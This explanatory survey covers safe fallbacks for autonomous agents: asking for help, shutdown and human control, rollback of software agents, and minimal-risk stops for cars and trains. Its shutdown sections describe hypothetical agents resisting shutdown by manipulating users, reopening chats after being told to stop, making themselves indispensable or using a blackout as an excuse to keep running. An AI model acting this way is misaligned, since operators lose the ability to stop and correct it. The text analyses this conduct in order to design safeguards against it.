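An uncertain agent can also ask a person what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can make mistakes they cannot repair. It proves that, in general, an agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the helper's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still keep the risk low.

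Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to do their task well. The agent asks when its situation is too different from those it has seen before. Each time step follows the same order:

1. The agent observes the situation.
2. It decides whether to ask.
3. If it asks, it sees what the helper would do.
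4. It acts.

The theory assumes that the situation cannot change between the agent's question and the answer, so waiting does no harm. This is reasonable when a surgeon is standing beside a surgical robot, but not when a robotaxi is queuing for an overloaded remote assistant. To cover the robotaxi, the theory would need to include what happens to the agent and those around it during the wait. The agent might then do better to pull over before asking.

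Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, point out that many simulators similarly pause while a language model chooses an action, which makes slow planners look better than they are. Zheng et al. instead advance the simulation by the thinking time multiplied by the frame rate, so five seconds of thought at 30 frames a second advances it by 150 frames. *RT-Safe* (2026) runs delivery tasks in two modes, with the simulator either paused or running while the agent thinks. In one recorded step with the simulator running, the agent collided with a pedestrian while still deciding what to do.

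The same problem affects agents that operate a computer screen. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent always responded to a notification successfully when the screen paused until it acted, but always failed when the screen kept running. The agent took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification disappeared after 4. A car at 30 m/s would travel 159 metres in 5.3 seconds.

A faster response would not always have been enough. In another test, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. It met the deadline but clicked where the balloon had been. At higher balloon speeds, the agent always missed when it used its first view and always hit when it used its latest view, even with the same response time. An agent that pauses to think should therefore look again before it acts.

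### Shutdown as a condition of human control

People who supervise an agent need a way to switch it off, and a harmful shutdown weakens their control even if the agent obeys them perfectly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out formally what such control requires. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever they would expect continuing to be worse than shutting down. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting down does no net harm on average. If *U*(off) is the benefit to the person when the agent shuts down, with zero as a neutral outcome, caution requires

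E[*U*(off)] ≥ 0,

where E is the expected value.

Together these conditions guarantee that the agent does the person no net harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The person's expected benefit is therefore at least as high as from a shutdown, and caution ensures that a shutdown's expected benefit is at least zero.

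An agent without caution can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent runs an electricity network badly, doing 5 units of harm an hour, and an abrupt shutdown would do 100 units of harm by causing a blackout. A vigilant operator who expects to find a replacement within a few hours leaves it running. The agent has never disobeyed an instruction, but the operator has no good way to stop it. If staff could take over the network without a blackout, the operator would shut the agent down at once.

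Carey and Everitt define caution using an average, which can hide dangerous moments. Suppose shutting an agent down brings 1 unit of benefit in 99 hours out of 100 and does 50 units of harm in the remaining hour. The average benefit is 0.49, so the agent counts as cautious, even though shutting it down in that one hour causes a disaster. Carey and Everitt note that each moment can be treated as a separate shutdown problem. Requiring caution at every moment would at least expose the dangerous hour.

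One suggested way to encourage caution is to use penalties such as attainable utility, which favour small or reversible effects. But these penalties need a baseline, and for an agent already running a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout. Designers would have to choose a safe handover procedure first and use it as the baseline, instead of expecting the penalty to produce one.

### Costly shutdown and resistance to shutdown

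A harmful shutdown is a different problem from an agent that resists shutdown. An ordinary delivery drone falls if someone cuts its motors in mid-air, but it does nothing to prevent the shutdown. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot that people could switch off without harm. If it were highly capable and trained to maximise conversation time, it might manipulate its user into continuing, or open a new chat window after being told to stop.

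The harm a shutdown causes depends on what relies on the agent at that moment. Whether the agent resists depends on its objectives and abilities. The drone's fall is therefore not evidence that drones will resist shutdown, nor is a chatbot's resistance evidence that switching it off is dangerous.

The two problems can still interact. An agent trained to prevent blackouts might delay its own shutdown because the shutdown would cause one. An agent with other reasons to keep running could use the blackout as an excuse. A safe handover removes both the reason and the excuse, though the second agent may still resist shutdown and would need other safeguards.

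An agent also needs a reason to keep the handover working. Carey and Everitt compare two ways to provide one, utility indifference and causal indifference. Under utility indifference, designers compensate the agent for the reward it would lose by shutting down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the shutdown instruction. But the agent plans as though the instruction will never come, so it may fail to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down. Under causal indifference, the agent ignores any effect it could have on whether the instruction comes, but it plans for both cases and so has a reason to stay ready to shut down. Neither method guarantees that people know enough to give the right instruction.

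For an electricity network, a prepared shutdown might begin by freezing new commands and passing the current settings to human operators or a simpler controller. The agent would lose access once they confirmed that they had control. The agent should not be the only judge of whether the handover is complete, because a faulty agent, or one that resists shutdown, could delay it indefinitely. As with the layered stops on robot arms, a separate timer could cut the agent's access after a fixed period. Staff would have to practise the handover to know how long to set the timer.

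### Software agents stopped halfway

Stopping a software agent that edits files, updates databases and calls online services can leave data half changed, even though the agent has no brakes to fail and no load to drop. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new format, and someone halts it after it has converted the database but before it has updated the website. Every customer who tries to log in then gets an error until someone finishes or reverses the job.

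Engineers often deal with this by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the system's state, and rolling back to it if the task fails. A single database can usually undo its own unfinished changes. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why this is harder for an agent, whose task may touch local files, a database, configuration settings and a web service. These must all return to the same point in the task. Restoring the database but not the web service creates the kind of mismatch the rollback was meant to repair. When several agents share data, the rollback must undo one agent's changes without damaging the others' work.

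For effects that no checkpoint captures, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking the agent has made. It acknowledges that this is not always possible, for example after the agent has sent an email.

Rolling back can make things worse by erasing the record of what the agent did. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces a cloud credential, a key that gives access to online services. The service creates the new key, but the agent fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent has no record of its request and makes it again, which creates a second new key and leaves the first untracked. This happens even though the checkpoint is intact and the recovery works as designed. Giving each request a unique number can prevent the duplicate, because the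 service can then recognise a repeated request and return the original key.

Few agent systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time, found some form of rollback in only 27. The 27 include works that only correct the agent's own memory or compensate for an unfinished task, and even fewer works undo effects on the outside world.

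An alternative is to hold changes back until the agent has finished. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into a transaction and stages their effects, so that it can abandon them together if something fails. In tests with scripted failures, the rollback itself took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. Most of the recovery time was spent running the failed step and checking that the task could continue. The tests covered only changes the system could control, so they provide little evidence about recovering from a payment or message that has already gone out.

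Staging changes gives such an agent a nearly harmless null action, because stopping before they take effect leaves the outside world unchanged. Most of the risk then comes in the short period when the changes are applied. A stop request that arrives during that period could wait until the agent reaches a consistent state, with a time limit in case it never does. An operator who sees an agent deleting the wrong files should still be able to stop it immediately to save the files that remain.

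## Choosing a fallback when every option carries risk

Halting a software agent that is deleting the wrong files saves the remaining files. An autonomous car that develops a fault on a motorway has no equally safe option. If it stops in its lane, another driver may hit it; if it moves to the shoulder, it may hit someone on the way; and if it drives on, the fault may get worse. It can only choose the option with the least expected harm.

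### What to add up

The inequality for a single stop used the harm risked in coming to rest (*D*), the rate of harm at rest (*r*) and the exposure time (*T*). Comparing several options takes one more term, because a stopped car also has to get away again. Let *B*(*x*) be the harm risked in leaving position *x*, whether the car drives off or a truck tows it. Then

expected harm of *x* = *D*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) × *T*(*x*) + *B*(*x*).

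Each term covers everyone the choice affects, including the passengers, the drivers behind, the recovery crew and anyone waiting for an ambulance the car is blocking. Driving on is also an option, and its *D* covers the rest of the journey, while its other terms are close to zero.

The safest places for a vehicle to wait can be the most dangerous to leave. Kröger and Brettin give a remote operator three options for a car on the hard shoulder: leave it there, let it limp to an exit or parking area, or send it back into traffic. Rejoining a motorway means pulling out from a standstill among fast vehicles. They accept that an operator might therefore keep a car on the shoulder even when it could continue its trip.

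A British guide, BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), combines risks in a similar way. It sorts both manoeuvres and stopping places into categories by risk, then uses the event that triggered the fallback to select the combination with the lowest overall risk. It excludes manoeuvres that do not end in a stop, and its scope does not mention the risk of leaving. ISO's standard for straight and in-lane stops only narrows the options, by setting out principles for deciding which manoeuvres a car *can* perform in a given situation.

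Risk categories such as "low" and "high" are easier to assign than probabilities, but harder to add together. A low-risk manoeuvre to a high-risk stopping place may be better or worse than a high-risk manoeuvre to a low-risk one, depending on how much the categories differ in risk and how long the car will wait there.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They give the chance of an injury collision and, for now, exclude the risk of leaving.

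| Option | Risk on the way | Risk per minute of waiting | Total for a 20-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0401 |
| Stop on the shoulder, sensors sound | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| Stop on the shoulder, side sensors damaged | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.051 |

The car should go to the shoulder if its sensors are working. Getting there is ten times as risky as braking in the lane, but waiting there is 40 times safer than waiting in the lane. Stopping in the lane becomes the better choice if the side sensors are damaged, because the car might steer into another vehicle on its way to the shoulder.

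The table's figure for stopping in a lane is far higher than the rough estimate of one injury collision per thousand live-lane stops on English motorways. The ranking depends only on the proportions between the figures, so dividing them all by 40 would leave the same option ahead in each case.

The length of the wait matters as much as the state of the sensors. With sound sensors, the two options are equal when

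0.0001 + 0.002*T* = 0.001 + 0.00005*T*,

which gives a *T* of about 28 seconds. The lane stop wins only if the car will be moving again sooner than that. With damaged sensors, the lane stop wins for any wait up to about 26 minutes. If the nearest recovery truck is an hour away, even a half-blind move to the shoulder does less expected harm than staying put.

Including the risk of driving off again slightly favours stopping in the lane. If that risk is 0.0005 from the lane and 0.002 from the shoulder, where the vehicle has to rejoin traffic, the break-even wait with working sensors rises from 28 to 74 seconds.

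Because the car cannot tell in advance which requests will be slow, it has to base its choice on the average wait, which may be much longer than the usual one. Suppose a remote assistant answers nine requests out of ten within 30 seconds, but the tenth takes 40 minutes. Based on the usual wait, stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder look almost equally harmful. But the average wait is about four and a half minutes, and over many requests the lane stops would do about seven times as much harm as the shoulder stops.

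It could instead wait in the lane for 30 seconds and move to the shoulder if nobody has answered. With the same figures, the total is 0.0014, close to the 0.0012 for going to the shoulder straight away. But this assumes that the move is no riskier from a standstill, which is doubtful if other drivers expect the car to stay put.

The product *r* × *T* is also valid only if the rate stays constant. If traffic builds up during the wait, or a hovering drone's battery runs out, the calculation has to treat each period separately and add the results.

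A comparison can also leave out the best option. Suppose the car with damaged side sensors is in a lane that becomes an exit three kilometres ahead, and driving that far carries a risk of 0.01. The car can then leave the motorway without changing lanes, and the total risk is about a quarter of that of stopping at once.

### How often, how risky and for how long

The comparison so far covers one fallback at a time, but whether the result is acceptable also depends on how often it happens. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) treat the minimal risk condition as a way to keep a driving system within its operational design domain. They argue for a hierarchy of such conditions because vehicles can degrade in many ways. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar's team would order the hierarchy by how restrictive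 each condition is.

Their criteria for accepting an MRC (how often, how risky and how quickly resolved) fit the sum above. If a car resorts to position *x* on average *f* times per hour of driving, and someone resolves a fraction *u* of such stops each minute, the average wait is 1/*u* minutes and

harm per hour of driving = *f* × (*D* + *r*/*u* + *B*).

A safer kind of stop can cause more collisions overall if it happens more often. Suppose a car stops in its lane once every 10,000 hours of driving and on the shoulder once every 100. Based on the 20-minute totals in the table, the lane stops would cause about 4 injury collisions per million hours of driving, and the shoulder stops would cause 20. The shoulder is still the right choice each time, but the maker has more to gain from preventing needless shoulder stops than from preventing lane stops.

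In the formula, faster rescue reduces only the harm that comes from waiting. Nearly all the harm of the lane stop comes from waiting, so halving the wait nearly halves the harm. On the shoulder, half the harm comes from getting there, which a quicker tow truck cannot reduce. For a fleet, *r* may also rise with the number of cars that stop together because, as Kröger and Brettin point out, a shoulder may not have room for several.

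Engineers can compare an hourly figure with a risk budget. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this for two motorway scenarios. In the first, a tree falls in front of an automated car in a German traffic jam. The framework estimates that this happens about 6 times per billion hours of driving, and requires no countermeasure because the risk is acceptable. In the second, a vehicle partly blocks the lane. If the automated car always drove on in the middle of its lane, the risk at one level of injury would be 2 per thousand hours. That is unacceptable, so the car needs a safety function, and the budget sets how often that function may fail.

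A fallback can take its share of the same budget, which limits how often the car may use even its best stopping place.

### Ways to decide

Designers can choose among several kinds of rule for selecting a fallback. These rules need different amounts of information, and not all of them require the car to calculate expected harm on the road. The last column shows how each would handle the car with damaged side sensors.

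| Way to decide | What the car needs to know | Choice with damaged side sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Which stopping places it can reach | Shoulder, if the ranking puts it first |
| Ranking updated on the road | Also the distance to each place, hazards there, and how far the fault lets it travel | Shoulder, unless the fault rules it out |
| Full optimisation | Every risk, rate and waiting time for every option | Lane for a 20-minute wait |
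| Limit on the worst case | The worst plausible figures for each option, and the limit | Shoulder, if the wait could last an hour and the limit is 0.06 |
| Rule fixed by place | Where it is, and what engineers decided for that place | Whatever they decided |

With a fixed ranking of stopping places, the car takes the best one it can reach. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019), an early industry scheme, based the response on environmental and vehicle conditions. This distinguishes more cases than a single ranking, but engineers still choose each response in advance.

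The Ford patent *Vehicle anomalous-condition response during autonomous driving* (Maus, Srinivasan and Kotte, 2022) ranks several manoeuvres, including leaving the motorway, stopping on the shoulder and stopping in the current lane, by expected risk. The car updates this ranking as it drives. While everything is working, it tracks the distance to a suitable end point for each manoeuvre, avoiding places with roadworks, pedestrians or stopped vehicles. When a fault occurs, the type of fault sets a distance limit, and the car takes the best-ranked manoeuvre that ends within it.

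For example, if the exit is 2 km away, the shoulder 200 metres away and the limit 500 metres, the car goes to the shoulder. It has done most of its preparation before the fault, which is an advantage. But in the patent's main claim, the fault affects the choice only through the distance limit. Damaged side sensors make the shoulder dangerous, but the car in this example would still go there because the shoulder is within the limit. Setting the limit to a few metres for this fault would prevent that, but would also rule out the safer drive to the exit.

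Full optimisation would catch such cases if the numbers were right. *Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* proposes handling risk with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly predicts the effects of possible actions and chooses the best sequence. A Coventry University thesis, *Decision making on mitigating a possible collision of an autonomous vehicle*, considers a car on a three-lane motorway with a possible collision in every lane. Its system selects the safest collision, which requires a plan for each lane change, an assessment of whether the change adds risk, and a model of how severe each collision would be.

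A limit on the worst case rejects any option whose worst outcome exceeds it. If the wait might last an hour, the worst total is 0.12 for the lane and 0.053 for the damaged car's move to the shoulder. A limit of 0.06 leaves only the shoulder. A limit of 0.01 rejects every option, so a second rule is needed, such as taking the option that exceeds the limit by the least.

Limits are more useful when they are set separately for each level of injury severity, because a single total can hide a small chance of a very severe injury. Suppose one option carries a 1% chance of a minor injury, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and another carries a 0.005% chance of a death, which counts as 100. The second option has half the expected harm, but a limit of 0.001% on the chance of a death would rule it out.

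*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) groups losses by severity and sets a risk threshold for each group to decide when a car should do more than brake. When the risk of an irreversible loss, such as an injury, exceeds its threshold, the car makes an evasive manoeuvre. In simulations of a T-junction, steering strategies avoided 81% of collisions and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. These results cover only one type of junction, in simulation, but they show that a fallback limited to braking can be much less effective than one that includes steering.

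### Running on to the next station

Railways have long used a rule based on the train's location. A train that stops in a tunnel because a passenger pulled the alarm may be harder to evacuate and harder for firefighters to reach than one at a platform.

BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* makes the effect of a passenger alarm depend on where the train is. At a platform, the train stops automatically. Elsewhere, the driver can keep it moving or stop it at a safe location, and it stops automatically only if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. Railway News' *EN 16334* explains that the system can apply the emergency brakes after a short delay, but the driver can override them to avoid stopping in places such as a tunnel or viaduct, and continue to a station.

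Comparing expected harm supports this distinction. An alarm at a platform may mean that a door has trapped someone as the train starts to move. In that case, every further metre adds harm, and help is already there. Between stations, an alarm is more likely to concern illness, violence or smoke, and a platform is a better place to deal with any of these. If stations are a kilometre apart and the train averages 40 km/h, it reaches the next one in at most a minute and a half.

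Driverless metros are often said to continue to the next station during an alarm. This makes sense for them, but it is less clear that the standards require it. Under the mainline rule, a driver judges whether the location is suitable for stopping, and the train stops by default if nobody responds. Without a driver, that default could leave passengers in a tunnel, so either the train or the control centre has to make the judgement.

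IEC's *Railway applications* (2005), a preliminary specification for driverless urban trains, assigns the handling of emergencies on unattended trains to the technical system, control-centre staff or both. Each project has to choose its responses through its own hazard analysis, because the specification does not prescribe specific ones. The full standard that followed, IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), has separate clauses on emergency stop demands, emergency calls, fire and stranded trains. iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, an alarm standard for metros, trams and light rail, covers communication between passengers and the driver or control centre.

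A rule that sends a train to the next station in an emergency requires only the train's location and confirmation that it can still move and that the track ahead is clear. The rule works because engineers have built a suitable stopping place every kilometre or so and kept other traffic off the line. Roads seldom have both, but a similar rule could suit a tunnel, where a car that can still drive safely should usually continue to the far end.

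The rule still needs exceptions. A train that has derailed or is dragging a person should stop at once. Someone also has to check that the station is safe. In Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, a train pulled into a station where another was already burning, and many of the 192 people who died had been on the second train.

### When the estimates are at their worst

Risk-based rules depend on estimates, which are likely to be poor when a car needs a fallback, because the damage that ended the trip may also have affected the sensors that would measure the danger. Arab and colleagues assume that the car can detect whether hazards are present and estimate the chance of a loss, but a car that has just hit a deer may be unable to do either.

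The car needs to rank its options correctly, but it doesn't need accurate risk totals. For a 20-minute wait, the shoulder remains the safer choice until the risk of getting there exceeds 0.0391, which is 39 times the risk with undamaged sensors. If the car can't tell whether its side sensors are working, it should still choose the shoulder unless the probability that they are damaged exceeds about 78%. If the true totals are close together, choosing the wrong option adds little risk.

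Some estimates also remain usable after the fault. Engineers can estimate *r* for each stretch of road from maps, traffic levels and crash records, and *T* from how long past rescues took. The car can store both before the trip. A sensor fault mainly changes *D*, so a car with damaged sensors could replace that figure with a pessimistic value from tests of the same fault.

Even a wide margin between the estimated harms of two options is unreliable if an estimate omits a hazard. The Cruise robotaxi had not recognized that a pedestrian was underneath it, so its estimate of the harm from pulling over could have been wrong by far more than a factor of 39. Before comparing options, a car should check whether it has enough information to move at all. That check should use a source other than the system that proposes the move, such as a separate sensor or a person with a camera view.

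Good figures for *D* will also be slow to collect. To be 95% confident that a manoeuvre causes an injury collision less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need to see about 3,000 attempts without one. At one shoulder stop per 100 hours of driving, that takes 300,000 hours, and collecting enough stops with a rare fault, such as damaged side sensors, would take much longer. Makers will have to rely on simulation and near misses for most entries, so the entries are better suited to ranking options broadly than to choosing between options with similar figures.

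### Whose harm counts

A company chooses which harms to count, and it has reason to favour its passengers, who are its customers. In another hypothetical example, a robotaxi in a city can stop in its lane or in a cycle lane.

| | Risk to passengers | Risk to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the traffic lane | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Stop in the cycle lane | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.0031 |

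A company that counts only harm to passengers would choose to stop in the cycle lane, even though stopping there does about three times as much harm overall because it forces cyclists into car traffic. If the robotaxi were empty, the company would have no safety reason to prefer one stopping place over another.

This is a reason to specify whose risk counts, and it applies to simple rules too. A fixed rule to stop in the cycle lane would do the same harm, and nobody would have had to write down the 0.003. A regulator can at least inspect an explicit sum.

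Some researchers already include people outside the car when they calculate risk. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) adjust the limits on a car's movements so that it meets risk criteria at several levels of injury. In their simulation, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows close behind the car. Braking harder protects the pedestrian but raises the risk of a rear-end collision, so a calculation that included only one of these risks would give the wrong answer.

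Choosing the fallback with the lowest total risk can be unfair, even if the total is accurate, because a large benefit to one group can outweigh harm to another. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that deciding whether an automated vehicle is safe enough involves regulatory, legal and wider ethical questions as well as net risk. One way to apply this to fallbacks is to limit the risk to each group separately. A car could then choose the least harmful option overall from those that keep the risk to cyclists, for example, below a fixed level.

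Some harms are hard to compare on a single scale. Delaying a tram by ten minutes is unlikely to injure anyone, but the same delay to an ambulance may lead to a patient's death. A designer could set a strict rule against blocking ambulances and consider tram delays only when two options are otherwise about equal. The designer then doesn't have to assign a value to every minute of delay, but still has to judge which harms matter more.

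### Verification and blame

A flexible rule is also harder to test. Engineers have one manoeuvre to verify if a car always brakes in its lane, but 300 combinations if it chooses among five manoeuvres after any of ten kinds of fault on six kinds of road, even before considering weather or traffic. Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations of evasive manoeuvres at one T-junction. They report covering all the conditions they set out to test, but those conditions differed only in the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road.

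Some flexible rules are easier to assess than others. If the rule is a table of 300 entries, engineers can print it out and an assessor can question each entry. An optimiser that calculates a new answer from continuous measurements has no such list, and a small change in its inputs may change the manoeuvre.

One approach is to verify the limits within which the system chooses. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026) outlines a safety argument in which the driving system must respect constraints that keep it within quantitative safety requirements, and the ODD specifies where the models behind those constraints hold. The safety filters for learning controllers follow the same idea. This works well for a requirement such as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but less well when the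 system must choose between two stopping places that both break the constraints.

If a car following a fixed rule hurts someone, its maker can point to the rule in its defence. When a car has weighed its options instead, a court may ask why it accepted a 4% chance of a collision. But a maker that adopts a fixed rule also accepts that risk, without calculating it. Investigators can learn more from a car that records its options, estimates and choice, but the maker's lawyers may prefer a fixed rule because it leaves fewer records that could be used against the company.

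### A simple default with listed exceptions

Designers can keep much of the benefit of comparing fallbacks by doing most of the comparison in advance. They would set one default, add the few most important exceptions, and test each of them. For a car, the default might be to stop at the nearest place out of traffic. Some possible exceptions follow.

| Situation | What the car does instead |
|---|---|
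| It may have hit someone, or has lost track of a person close by | Stays still until a person has checked |
| Its brakes, steering or power are about to fail | Stops at once, while it still can |
| It cannot confirm that the way out of traffic is clear | Stops in its lane, braking gently |
| It is in a tunnel or on a level crossing and can still drive safely | Continues to the far side first |
| An emergency vehicle needs the space | Moves out of its path |

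In three of the five, the car stops or stays where it is. The design therefore still includes stopping, but for stated reasons that an assessor can check.

Exceptions can conflict. A car on a level crossing needs to move off it, but may also have lost track of a pedestrian, which is a reason to stay still. The order of the table could determine which exception takes priority, but a car that stays still on a railway line also needs a way to warn trains. Five exceptions make ten possible pairs, and engineers have to decide the priority in each. Every new exception adds more pairs, so the list should stay short.

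Every exception must also be accurate enough to be worth having. Suppose the side sensors in the worked example are damaged in 5% of fallbacks, and the wait is always 20 minutes. These are the average totals for four rules.

| Rule | Average expected harm per fallback |
|---|---|
| Always stop in the lane | 0.0401 |
| Always go to the shoulder | 0.0045 |
| Shoulder, except when the sensors are damaged | 0.0039 |
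| Same, but the car wrongly reports damage in 5% of cases with sound sensors | 0.0057 |

Choosing the right default removes almost 90% of the harm. Adding a perfect exception for damaged sensors removes only a little more, because such damage is rare and stopping in the lane is also dangerous. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the exception does more harm than good because it stops cars with working sensors in the lane. It is worth including only if the rate stays below about 1.5%. On a slow city street, where a needless lane stop does much less harm, the exception could be worth including even with a much higher rate.
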